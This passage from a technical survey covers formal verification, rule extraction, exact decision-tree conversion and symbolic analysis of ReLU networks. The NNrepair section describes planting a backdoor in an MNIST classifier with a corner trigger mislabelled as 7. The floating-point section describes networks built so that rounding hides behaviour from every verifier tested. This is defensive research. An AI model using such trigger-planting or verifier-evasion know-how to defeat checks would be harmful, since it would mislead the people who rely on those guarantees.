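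A pattern verified with a solver covered up to 84% of test images, whereas guarantees built around individual training images covered none. Scale is also a problem for this approach. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) estimates smaller patterns for larger networks but describes formally verifying those patterns as impractical with current tools.

A third use, distillation, can save time even with rules that have only been checked on data. If an image matches a rule at an inner layer, the network stops early and returns the rule's label. Gopinath and colleagues tested this on a more accurate MNIST network with eight hidden layers, using rules from a layer of 4,608 neurons. Rules that were at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images cut the running time by 22%. Accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, which means about 70% more errors.

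### The 2025 version of the tool

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe a more automated version in *Prophecy*. Its rules can test whether a neuron is on or off, and can also compare its value with any threshold. It replaces the Reluplex solver with Marabou.

A proof from this version covers only part of a rule. The tool finds the lowest and highest values that each input and each neuron in the chosen layer took on the supporting data, then uses Marabou to check the rule only for inputs within those ranges. A false rule can pass this check. In the example network, only A supports the rule "h1 on, h2 on → high", so the ranges shrink to the single point A, where the label is "high". If the first check fails, the tool restricts the layer's values to those of one supporting input. If necessary, it then restricts the input itself to that single point, which makes the proof trivial.

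On an MNIST network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule has 12 conditions, matched 4,332 training images and had 100% precision on test images. However, it uses the network's final layer, whose ten neurons give the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and caps the score of every other digit except 9 at a lower value. This is close to saying that the network answers 5 when 5 has the highest score.

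A rule for the digit 2, based on 15 on/off states in the layer before, is more informative but weaker. It matched 917 training images and had a test precision of 94.66%. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

Prophecy's developers have also used it to repair networks, detect poisoned inputs and predict whether an individual answer is correct. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools for predicting correctness. DeepInfer, one of the two, generally performed best, but only Prophecy handled both images and tabular data without modification.

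A trial on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was less successful. The researchers recorded 263,168 activations per image and looked for rules that separate images CLIP classified correctly from those it got wrong. The best rule for correct answers fitted the training data perfectly. On the test images its precision was 67%, about the same as CLIP's overall accuracy, so images that matched the rule were no more likely to be classified correctly. With so many activations and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find a perfect fit by chance.

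### Which rules a person can read

An input property is a set of inequalities, each of which may involve every input. To make these rules easier to read, Gopinath and colleagues fit a box inside the region the inequalities define, with a separate range for each input. They use a linear program to maximize the total width of the ranges. In the example network, the region x1 + x2 ≤ 1 contains the box where x1 and x2 are both at most 0.5. Every input in the box is still guaranteed the label "low", but the box covers only half of the region's area.

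This works well for ACAS Xu, whose inputs have familiar meanings. One box from a proved rule gives "clear of conflict" when:

- the intruder is between 37,087 and 60,760 feet away;
- its direction is between 1.28 and 1.57 radians from the drone's heading, which is almost directly to one side;
- it is flying in the opposite direction, at −3.14 radians;
- the drone's speed is between 837 and 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's is between 232 and 611.

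An aviation expert can judge whether this advice makes sense. But the box covers only an isolated slice of the network's behaviour, because it allows just one value for the intruder's heading. The heading also has a single value in 16 of the 20 boxes that the paper lists for proved rules, and it varies by only about 0.01 radians in the other four.

Another method starts with a specific input and frees its values one at a time, as long as a solver confirms that the rule still applies. For one "clear of conflict" rule, this showed that neither aircraft's speed mattered when the intruder was 48,608 feet directly behind the drone with a heading of −2.83 radians. Domain experts confirmed that this property was valid and said it was new to them.

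For MNIST, a box has 784 ranges, one per pixel, so the researchers displayed boxes as pictures with every pixel at its minimum or maximum. Boxes from one input property showed similar images, while boxes from one layer property showed the same digit in different handwriting. A box around a 1 that the network had mistaken for a 2 yielded more images with the same error. These pictures help a developer see what a rule covers, but they do not express the rule in words.

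A layer property on an image network usually remains a list of neuron numbers. One response is to make the postcondition more meaningful. Feature-guided analysis, which builds on Prophecy, learns rules for features such as a shadow on a runway. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated the method on MNIST and on images of lymphoma, and compared their results with the original ones. Recall is the share of inputs with the feature that the rule matches:

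| Task | Average conditions per rule | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway tracking | 3.5 | 76.65% | 61.88% |
| Objects in driving scenes | 18.1 | 74.25% | 32.13% |
| MNIST digits | 23.4 | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma types | 14.0 | 99.37% | 46.08% |

Formica and colleagues call these rules "sufficiently compact (and therefore likely to be interpretable by engineers)", but they did not test this with engineers. Their MNIST rule for the digit 2 has twelve conditions, the first of which is that neuron 2 of the last layer exceeds 6.21. An engineer can check whether an image satisfies such a rule, but learns little about what in the image led to the answer. As in the 2025 Prophecy example, the rules for six of the ten digits use the final scores.

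Covering more inputs makes the descriptions longer. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joins several rules for the same feature with "or". Each input can reach only one leaf of a tree, so the rules' recalls add up. On MNIST, combining up to ten rules per feature raised average test recall from 59.55% to 85.31%, while precision fell by less than one percentage point. Raising the recall target to 95% increased the average description length from about 20 conditions to about 780.

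The length of the descriptions depends heavily on the network. For one of the two lymphoma networks, a single rule with an average of 4.5 conditions had a recall of about 89%, and about 11 conditions were enough for 96%. The other network, which lacks the first one's extra ReLU and dropout layers, needed far longer descriptions for the same images.

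## Listing every path of a small network

Prophecy's rules describe selected parts of a network's behaviour. In 2022, two groups at TU Dortmund University tried to describe all of it. One group, which included Schlüter and Nolte, arranged a network's feasible paths in a decision tree that gives the same output as the network for every input. The other group listed the feasible paths in advance so that a solver could check a property on each path separately. Both methods are hard to scale because the number of paths grows very quickly with the number of ReLUs and inputs.

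### Typed Affine Decision Structures

Schlüter, Nolte and two colleagues call their tree a Typed Affine Decision Structure, or TADS. "Affine" is the precise mathematical term for a linear formula with a constant term, and "typed" means each tree has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Each inner node contains a linear test on the network's inputs, with a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. Each leaf contains a linear formula. To find the output for an input, a reader starts at the top, follows the answers to a leaf and applies its formula.

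The example network from the earlier sections has a TADS with three tests and four leaves, one for each feasible path. The top node tests whether x1 + x2 > 1, and each branch then tests whether x1 > x2. The third ReLU has no test because the method in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* removes any test whose result follows from earlier ones. The method also merges parts of the tree that compute the same function, so several branches can lead to the same node.

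The paper proves that the tree and the network agree on every input. The proof compares an ordinary run on an input x with the symbolic run, one statement at a time. Suppose the formulas stored so far, applied to x, give the values in the ordinary run. A weighted sum preserves this agreement, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is also linear. At an if-statement, both runs evaluate the same comparison, so x satisfies the condition of only the branch that the ordinary run takes. After the last statement, the stored formula therefore gives the network's output.

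Researchers outside Dortmund have also converted networks into trees exactly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for ReLU networks that choose the action with the highest score. The resulting tree makes the same choice as the network for every input.

### Thirteen paths out of 128

Schlüter and Nolte illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, a and b, and seven ReLUs in two layers:

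- p1 = ReLU(a + 2b), p2 = ReLU(a − 2b), p3 = ReLU(−a − 2b) and p4 = ReLU(−a + 2b)
- q1 = ReLU(p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 − 2), q2 = ReLU(p1 − 6) and q3 = ReLU(p4 − 6)
- output = −q1 + 3·q2 + 3·q3

For the input (8, 1), the first layer gives 10, 6, 0 and 0. The second layer gives 14, 4 and 0, so the output is −14 + 12 = −2.

In the tree, the same input passes four tests:

| Test | Left-hand side at (8, 1) | Answer |
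|---|---|---|
| a + 2b ≥ 0 | 10 | yes |
| a − 2b ≥ 0 | 6 | yes |
| 2a − 2 ≥ 0 | 14 | yes |
| a + 2b − 6 ≥ 0 | 4 | yes |

The leaf at the end of this path contains the formula a + 6b − 16, which also gives 8 + 6 − 16 = −2.

The first two answers imply that p1 is a + 2b, p2 is a − 2b, and p3 and p4 are zero. The sum inside q1 is then 2a − 2, and the sum inside q2 is a + 2b − 6. The sum inside q3 is always −6, so q3 needs no test. The output is −(2a − 2) + 3(a + 2b − 6), which simplifies to a + 6b − 16.

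Seven ReLUs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations of on and off, but the tree has only 13 leaves:

| First two tests | Formulas at the leaves |
|---|---|
| a + 2b ≥ 0 and a − 2b ≥ 0 | a + 6b − 16; −2a + 2; 0 |
| a + 2b ≥ 0 and a − 2b < 0 | 8b − 34; 3a + 2b − 16; −3a + 2b − 16; −4b + 2; 0 |
| a + 2b < 0 and a − 2b ≥ 0 | 4b + 2; 0 |
| a + 2b < 0 and a − 2b < 0 | −a + 6b − 16; 2a + 2; 0 |

Most combinations are impossible because the ReLUs depend on one another. The sum inside p3 is the negative of the sum inside p1, so p1 and p3 cannot both be on. The same holds for p2 and p4. In the second layer, q2 and q3 must be off whenever q1 is off, because four non-negative numbers that add up to 2 or less cannot include one above 6. A few other patterns occur only for inputs exactly on a boundary, such as p1 and p3 both being off when a + 2b = 0. The tree assigns those inputs to a neighbouring leaf, which gives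 the same output.

The four zero leaves together cover one rectangle, where a is between −1 and 1 and b is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the function has only ten pieces. The tree divides the rectangle into four because the first layer's ReLUs switch inside it, even though switching there doesn't affect the output.

### Subtracting one network from another

A complete tree, unlike a single path, can be used to compare whole networks. To subtract one TADS from another, a program attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, removes the infeasible paths, and subtracts the formulas at the leaves. If every remaining leaf is zero, the two networks compute the same function. Otherwise, the nonzero leaves show where the networks differ and by how much. In the worst case, the result's size is the product of the two original sizes.

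*Towards Rigorous Understanding* demonstrates this on two small networks with the same architecture but different training settings. Both learned a continuous version of exclusive-or, in which the output should be near 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and near 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tree for their difference was only about twice as large as either network's own tree. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in just eight regions, all near the centre of the square, far from the four points that define the task.

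The researchers then treated the networks as classifiers, counting an output of 0.5 or more as 1 and anything lower as 0. The classifiers agreed at the centre, where the raw outputs differed most, and disagreed mainly along the borders between the two classes. A ReLU network cannot represent the jump at 0.5, but a TADS can, because neighbouring leaves may contain unrelated formulas.

### Partial trees

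Schlüter and Nolte acknowledge that exhaustive symbolic execution is "almost always infeasible" for networks of practical interest. They therefore propose partial TADS, in which some branches stop early. Each unfinished leaf stores the current values as formulas in the inputs and the number of the next program statement, so an analyst can resume from any unfinished leaf. The partial tree becomes a full one when every leaf reaches the end of the program.

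In the example, an analyst who cares only about inputs that take the same path as (8, 1) could follow the four tests on that path and leave the other branches unexplored. The partial tree would have one finished leaf, with the formula a + 6b − 16, and four unfinished ones. The unfinished leaf for a + 2b < 0 would contain the values 0, a − 2b, −a − 2b and −a + 2b, and the program would resume there at the if-statement for p2.

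DeepCheck's analysis of one image amounts to a partial tree with a single finished leaf. An analyst can start from such a path and add others as needed, without repeating the work on the statements the paths share. But a property that holds on every finished leaf may still fail on an unfinished one, so a partial tree can support a proof only if its finished leaves cover all the inputs the property concerns.

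### Checking feasibility layer by layer

Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, listed paths in order to verify properties. DSE stands for dynamic symbolic execution, which they applied to every feasible path of the translated program. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the feasible on/off combinations of the first layer.
2. Extend each of them with every combination for the next layer, and use a solver to find which of the longer paths are feasible.
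3. Keep the feasible ones and repeat step 2 until the last layer.
4. For each remaining path, ask the solver for an input that follows the path and violates the property. If no path has such an input, the property holds.

The method saves work because adding constraints can never make an infeasible path feasible. Böing and colleagues give the example of two ReLUs that multiply the same input by w and −w, which cannot both be on. In a network with 19 ReLUs, one such conflict eliminates a quarter of the 524,288 possible on/off patterns. A program that lists all the patterns before checking any must detect the same conflict separately in every pattern that contains it.

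They tested the method on two networks and measured elapsed time:

| ReLUs | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | List all 524,288 patterns, then check each | Unfinished after 5 days |
| 19 | Check feasibility layer by layer | 5 hours |
| 19 | The same, in parallel | 50 minutes |
| 38 | Check feasibility layer by layer, in parallel | 15 hours |
| 38 | Check one property on the listed paths, in parallel | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
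| 38 | Check the property on the whole network with MathSAT | 43 minutes |
| 38 | Check the property on the whole network with Z3 | 5.9 days |

For a single property, MathSAT, a solver optimised for linear arithmetic, was about 20 times faster than listing the paths and then checking them. But the list can be reused, so the time spent making it matters less when an engineer checks many properties of the same network. If each property took as long as this one, the list would start to save time at the 24th.

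The comparison with Z3 is more favourable, since Böing and colleagues also used Z3 for their own queries. Splitting the problem into paths reduced the time from 5.9 days to about 15 hours, even for one property. Some of this gain may come from hardware, because the path-based version ran in parallel on a server with 72 processors. Böing and colleagues call the results preliminary and their implementation very unoptimized.

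They also report that only about 1% of the patterns were feasible in their tests. The share varies between networks. It is about 10% in Schlüter and Nolte's example, and it must have been far below 1% on the network with 38 ReLUs, because 1% of 2³⁸ is about 2.7 billion paths. Checking that many in 5 minutes 25 seconds would take more than eight million solver queries per second. The share also depends on the number of inputs, which Böing and colleagues do not report for either network.

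### How the number of paths grows

A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. For a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the maximum number that can occur is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

With two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and the regions are the areas between the lines. The first line divides the plane into two regions. It also splits the second line into two segments, each of which cuts one region in two. In general, the kth line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines and adds k regions. A hundred lines therefore produce 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions, which matches C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + C(100, 2) = 1 + 100 + 4,950.

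Hanin and Rolnick point out that random weights and biases give exactly this number, because random lines are almost never parallel and three of them almost never meet at one point. Special weights can give fewer regions. The first layer of Schlüter and Nolte's example has four ReLUs, so it could have up to 11 regions, but its switching lines coincide in pairs, so it has only four.

The number of inputs has an enormous effect. For one layer of 100 ReLUs, the maximum is:

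| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

In deeper networks, the switching lines of later layers bend wherever they cross a line from an earlier layer. A bent line can cross another line several times, so the maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick examined whether networks come close to this maximum in practice. They proved that, for random weights and biases that meet certain conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube of input space is at most

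(T × N)ᵈ / d!,

where N is the total number of ReLUs, d is the number of inputs and T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases vary. The formula applies when N is at least d. Depth does not appear in it, although it can affect T.

The reason is easiest to see for a network with one input, where a ReLU creates a new region each time its weighted sum crosses zero. To cross zero many times, the sum needs steep slopes or precisely coordinated weights. Random weights rarely provide either, and training does not seem to produce them easily.

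Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in networks with three layers of 32 ReLUs, 96 in total. Along lines through MNIST images, they found about 96 regions. For networks with only two inputs, the count before training was close to 96²/2 = 4,608, although 96 ReLUs have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible on/off patterns. Training changed these numbers by at most a small factor. The counts rose only slightly even when they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task on which extra regions should help.

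Listing every region of an image network can still be hard despite these results. The theorem's bound returns to 2ᴺ when a network has more inputs than ReLUs, and a network that takes MNIST images has 784 inputs. Schlüter and Nolte's warning about exponential growth is therefore compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's finding of surprisingly few regions. Listing every region may be practical for a network with two or three inputs, even if it has many ReLUs, but a much smaller network that takes whole images as input can have too many regions to list.

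### Reducing the number of inputs

One way to get an exact list is therefore to describe the network on only a small slice of its input space. ExactLine does this for straight lines, and *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) also describes an exact method for flat, two-dimensional slices. Every piece of a two-dimensional slice is a polygon, which a program can store as a list of corners. Hanin and Rolnick used the same fact to count regions without a general-purpose solver. Their program calculated a ReLU's weighted sum at each corner of a polygon and cut the polygon in two if the sums differed in sign.

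Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate their method with a network of three inputs and four ReLUs. They fix the third input at 0 and let the other two vary between 0 and 3, so the inputs form a square. The four ReLUs have 16 possible on/off patterns, but only six occur in the square, each in its own piece. One ReLU is off throughout the square. The lines where the other three switch on or off would divide the square into seven pieces if every pair crossed inside it, but two of the lines meet only at its edge.

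They also applied the method to a network for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Prophecy's developers analysed. They varied the intruder's position and drew an exact map of the network's advice. The map showed a band of positions, behind the aircraft and to its left, where the network recommended a weak left turn, towards the intruder. The calculation took seconds, but each map covers only one combination of the aircraft's speeds and headings.

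Some controllers have only two inputs, so a two-dimensional slice covers their entire input space. One of their examples is a network that keeps a pendulum upright based on the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. They used the exact pieces to calculate which states three such controllers could reach after each time step. Within the same time limit, this method verified significantly more steps than the solver Reluplex, and it found that one controller violated the safety requirement.

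*SyReNN* (2021) describes an open-source tool, based on this work, that accepts line segments and flat polygons. The tool handles both convolutional and fully connected layers. It uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so the boundaries and formulas it returns are exact except for rounding error.

In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of inputs in another way. They compressed MNIST images with principal component analysis, which replaces the 784 pixels with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. They then trained networks with five layers of ten neurons on the compressed images.

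| Inputs | Test accuracy | Nodes in the tree around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | about 74% | about 4,600 |
| 784 (uncompressed) | 91% | no tree reported |

Each tree covers only inputs within 0.3 of one image in every compressed coordinate, and shows which of them the network classifies correctly. For the two-input tree, the researchers used an image of a 9. Every path to an "incorrect" leaf describes a set of adversarial examples, and they used one such path to find an almost identical image that the network labelled 5. The six-input tree was about 90 times as large, but it described a different network near an image of a 1, so the two sizes do not give a reliable growth rate.

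A tree without any "incorrect" leaf would prove that small changes to the original pixels cannot change the answer. If no pixel changes by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, no compressed coordinate changes by more than about 0.3. The proof would cover the new network together with its compression step, but not an existing network that reads the full image. Nolte and colleagues consider this acceptable if the new network is accurate enough. Accuracy could still reach 90% after compression to about a tenth of the original number of inputs, but that leaves nearly 80 inputs, far more than the six in their largest tree.

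### Is an exact tree an explanation?

*Towards Rigorous Understanding* presents a TADS as a precise solution to the "model explanation" problem, which is to describe an entire model in a form people can understand. The paper argues that the tree computes the same function as the network, so it cannot mislead the way approximations such as LIME can, and that people can understand decision trees and linear formulas. For the second claim, it relies on a survey of explanation methods that lists trees, rules and linear models as easy to understand. The paper acknowledges that a TADS may be exponentially larger than the network, and describes the conversion as a "trade of size for transparency".

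The theorem proves the first part, but the second is much less certain. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A TADS is also harder to read than a typical decision tree, which tests one named feature at a time. Each test in a TADS can involve every input, so a single test on an uncompressed MNIST image may contain 784 weights and a constant.

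An exact tree can even obscure a simple pattern. For the exclusive-or task, the researchers suggest that a person would write |x − y|, which has two linear pieces. Their trained networks were much larger than this function requires, because training failed on substantially smaller ones, and the resulting trees have many more leaves. The trees reproduce the irregularities left by training, so a reader would have to notice without help that the function is roughly |x − y|. The researchers acknowledge that trained networks contain a lot of such noise and hope that a TADS can help to remove it. They also recognise that this is circular, because an analyst needs the tree to simplify the network but may have to simplify the network before the tree is small enough to build.

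The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader objection in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. He argues that the diagram looks easy to understand mostly because of its labels. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged but makes the diagram look far less interpretable. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and writing a model in symbols does not do this.

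The 13-leaf tree supports this argument. A reader can follow every step from (8, 1) to a + 6b − 16 and still have no idea what the network is for, because a and b have no meaning. A TADS shows how the network calculates its output, but not what the parts of the calculation represent.

The objection is weaker when the inputs have known meanings. A TADS expresses every test and formula in terms of the network's inputs, so it has no unexplained inner variables. For ACAS Xu, an engineer could check each test against knowledge of how aircraft move, as with Prophecy's boxes. The pixels of an image also have known meanings, but a weighted sum of 784 brightness values rarely corresponds to anything a person would name, such as a loop or a stroke. Eliminating the inner variables may even make an image network harder to understand if some of its neurons responded to recognisable features.

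One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that size also affects interpretability. If one model needs 5 parameters and another needs 5,000 for the same task, it is reasonable to call the smaller one more interpretable, even without labels. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. By this standard, converting a network into a TADS usually makes it less interpretable. Nolte and colleagues' six-input network has roughly 500 to 600 weights and biases. The tree for the neighbourhood of one image has about 4,600 nodes, nearly all of them tests with six weights and a constant, so it contains about 32,000 numbers.

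TADS are therefore convincing as explanations only for small networks whose inputs have familiar meanings. A shorter program that only approximates the network may be easier to read, but it isn't guaranteed to match the network's output. That guarantee is valuable even when nobody can read the whole tree, because a computer can search the tree for inputs on which two networks disagree or for an adversarial example near a given image.

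## Java and C analysis tools applied to translated networks

If a trained network can be written as an ordinary program, existing program analysers should be able to handle it. Most of the systems described so far don't use these analysers. DeepCheck, for example, keeps its own arrays of coefficients, and DeepConcolic writes linear programs directly. Two other projects tested general-purpose analysers. NeuroSPF runs translated networks in a symbolic execution engine for Java, and NeuroCodeBench is a collection of test problems for C verifiers.

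### NeuroSPF: from Keras to Java

Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroSPF*, start with a network built in Keras, a machine-learning library, and prepare it for Symbolic PathFinder, the Java engine. Their translator produces:

- Java code for the layers, in which each ReLU layer is a loop around one if-statement;
- files containing the weights and biases;
- a description of the layers and their dimensions;
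- a settings file that names the solver and gives the range of the symbolic variables, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.

Loading the weights is a serious bottleneck because reading files in Symbolic PathFinder is very slow. The tool runs programs in its own virtual machine, which interprets the Java instructions so that it can track symbols. NeuroSPF therefore loads the weights with "peer classes", which run on the ordinary Java virtual machine.

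The analyst then marks some inputs, weights or biases as symbolic, and the rest keep their usual values. In one demonstration, Usman and colleagues took an image of an 8, made one pixel near the centre symbolic, and added an assertion that fails if the label is not 8. After 54 seconds, NeuroSPF reported that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 changed the label to 9. Unlike DeepCheck's search, NeuroSPF's can also explore paths on which the pixel switches a ReLU on or off.

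For a single pixel, trial and error would have been faster. The plain Java version of the network labelled 100 images in 0.2 seconds, so trying all 256 brightness levels would take about half a second. Three pixels have nearly 17 million combinations, which would take more than nine hours at that speed. A solver could be worthwhile for three pixels, but the paper does not report an attack on more than one.

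Usman and colleagues also measured how long it took to label 100 images in each setting, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Keras | Plain Java | Symbolic PathFinder alone | NeuroSPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lower accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | Unfinished | 34.1 s |
| MNIST, higher accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 2,424.3 s | 43.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 890,000 parameters | 0.1 s | 4.2 s | Unfinished | 1,908.1 s |

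The peer classes greatly reduce the running time, but NeuroSPF still needs about 19 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, roughly 450 times as long as plain Java. Usman and colleagues warn that these times "do not give an indication of the scalability of a symbolic analysis". They measure the overhead of running a network inside the engine, but the time a symbolic analysis takes also depends on the number of symbolic variables and the paths and constraints they produce. Usman and colleagues expect that making every input symbolic will probably not scale, for the same reason that listing every path did not in the previous section.

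### Repairing a network with symbolic weights

A solver can search for an input that changes the network's output if the inputs are symbolic, or for weights that correct the output on known inputs if the weights are symbolic. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) presents a repair tool, built on NeuroSPF, that uses symbolic weights.

Their example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and a score for each of two classes. The input (1.5, 2) belongs to class 0, but the scores tie, and the network resolves ties in favour of class 1. On the inputs that the network correctly assigns to class 0, the first neuron of the second layer is off and the second is on. NNrepair learns such patterns with the decision-tree method used in Prophecy. On the failing input, the first neuron is on, because its weighted sum is

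2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875.

NNrepair adds an unknown δ to the weight −1.5 and requires the neuron to be off:

2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0.

This holds if δ is at most about −0.318. Further constraints keep the neuron off for the two inputs that the network already assigns to class 0. The solver returns δ = −0.4, which changes the weight to −1.9 and corrects the label.

The constraints are linear because the repair changes only one layer. The values entering that layer, 2.5 and 2.75, come from an ordinary run and stay fixed. If two consecutive layers had unknown weights, the constraints would contain products of unknowns and be much harder to solve.

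On real networks, NNrepair selects weights that carry more signal on failing inputs than on correctly classified ones. It repairs the network separately for each class, then combines the results. It can also repair the last layer, using the correct label as the target instead of the activation pattern.

Repair raised accuracy most on an MNIST network with a backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding a small mark to some training images and mislabeling them. This network classified any image with a white square in the corner as a 7. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on marked images from 10.38% to 55.94% and lowered it on ordinary images by 3.11 percentage points. The same approach gained only 3.77 points on a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor. For networks with no planted fault, the best improvement in ordinary test accuracy was 0.20 points.

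These repairs come with no guarantees for inputs outside the set used to compute them. Symbolic PathFinder took 15 to 60 minutes to produce the constraints for each class, while the Z3 solver solved them within a minute. Each constraint is a weighted sum of recorded values, so a short program using array operations could probably generate them much faster.

### Rounding and the choice of code

A stronger reason to analyse source code is that it specifies details that a network's mathematical description omits. Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant digits, and round the result of each operation. The program can therefore violate a property that holds when the network is computed with exact real numbers.

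Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate this with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign rises whenever x rises. Near 15, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are s = 2⁻²⁰ apart, or about 0.00000095. Above 16 the gap doubles, so adding 1 to x can force the computer to round:

| x | Exact 1 + x | Stored 1 + x | Computed SoftSign |
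|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.93750000 |
| 15 + s | 16 + s | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2s | 16 + 2s | 16 + 2s | 0.93750000 |
| 15 + 3s | 16 + 3s | 16 + 4s | 0.93749994 |
| 15 + 4s | 16 + 4s | 16 + 4s | 0.93750000 |

Manino and colleagues use the inputs 15 and 15 + 3s as their counterexample. From the first to the second, the exact function rises by about 0.00000001, but the computed one falls by about 0.00000006. At 15 + 3s, the computer rounds the denominator up, which makes the quotient too small.

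Applying a ReLU involves no rounding, but computing the weighted sum before it does. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If a neuron adds a bias of −0.5 to this sum, its ReLU is off in 32-bit arithmetic and on in 64-bit arithmetic. The same input can therefore follow different paths even when the weights are the same. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

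NeuroSPF's translation could introduce such differences because its Java code uses 64-bit numbers, whereas TensorFlow, the library on which Keras usually runs, normally uses 32-bit numbers. The accuracy figures matched in the tests above, but some inputs may still take different paths in the two versions.

In trained networks, these differences are usually tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier, a program that guarantees that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. The certifier had been formally verified, but its guarantee assumed exact arithmetic. Murray found violations on three normally trained networks, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size, and found none at the sizes researchers normally test.

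Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The altered network was 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found an image within the guaranteed distance that the network labelled differently. The same method produced 204 false guarantees on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

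Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour. A proof about source code helps only if the engineer deploys that code and the compiler and hardware preserve its arithmetic. For example, a proof about a C translation does not cover a version of the network that adds numbers in a different order on a graphics processor.

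### Testing eight C verifiers

To test whether software verifiers can provide such proofs, Manino and colleagues created NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each leaves its inputs unspecified within a given range, runs the function or network, and calls an error routine if the output breaks a stated rule. A verifier should report "safe" if no input can trigger the error routine and "unsafe" if one can. The correct result is "safe" for 450 programs and "unsafe" for 462.

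Manino and colleagues established most of these answers without relying on a verifier. For functions of a single 32-bit number, they tried every possible input. Other networks encode logic formulas that the researchers built to be satisfiable or contradictory. Such a network can check that an input x between 0 and 1 represents "true" or "false" by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals zero only if x is 0 or 1.

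Another 331 tasks come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for specialised neural network verifiers. Manino and colleagues confirmed the "unsafe" answers by running the C code on known counterexamples, and dropped two tasks because none of their counterexamples worked in the C code. The 125 "safe" answers are less certain because they rely on verifiers that assumed exact arithmetic.

Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. Manino and colleagues used the settings that its developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024, the main software verification competition:

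| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |

On average, the tools were correct on 11% of the tasks and incorrect on 3%, but the tools differed widely. CBMC solved the most tasks, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. ESBMC solved fewer than half as many and made no errors. All of the researchers help develop ESBMC, though they ran it unmodified, and anyone can check its verdicts against the known answers.

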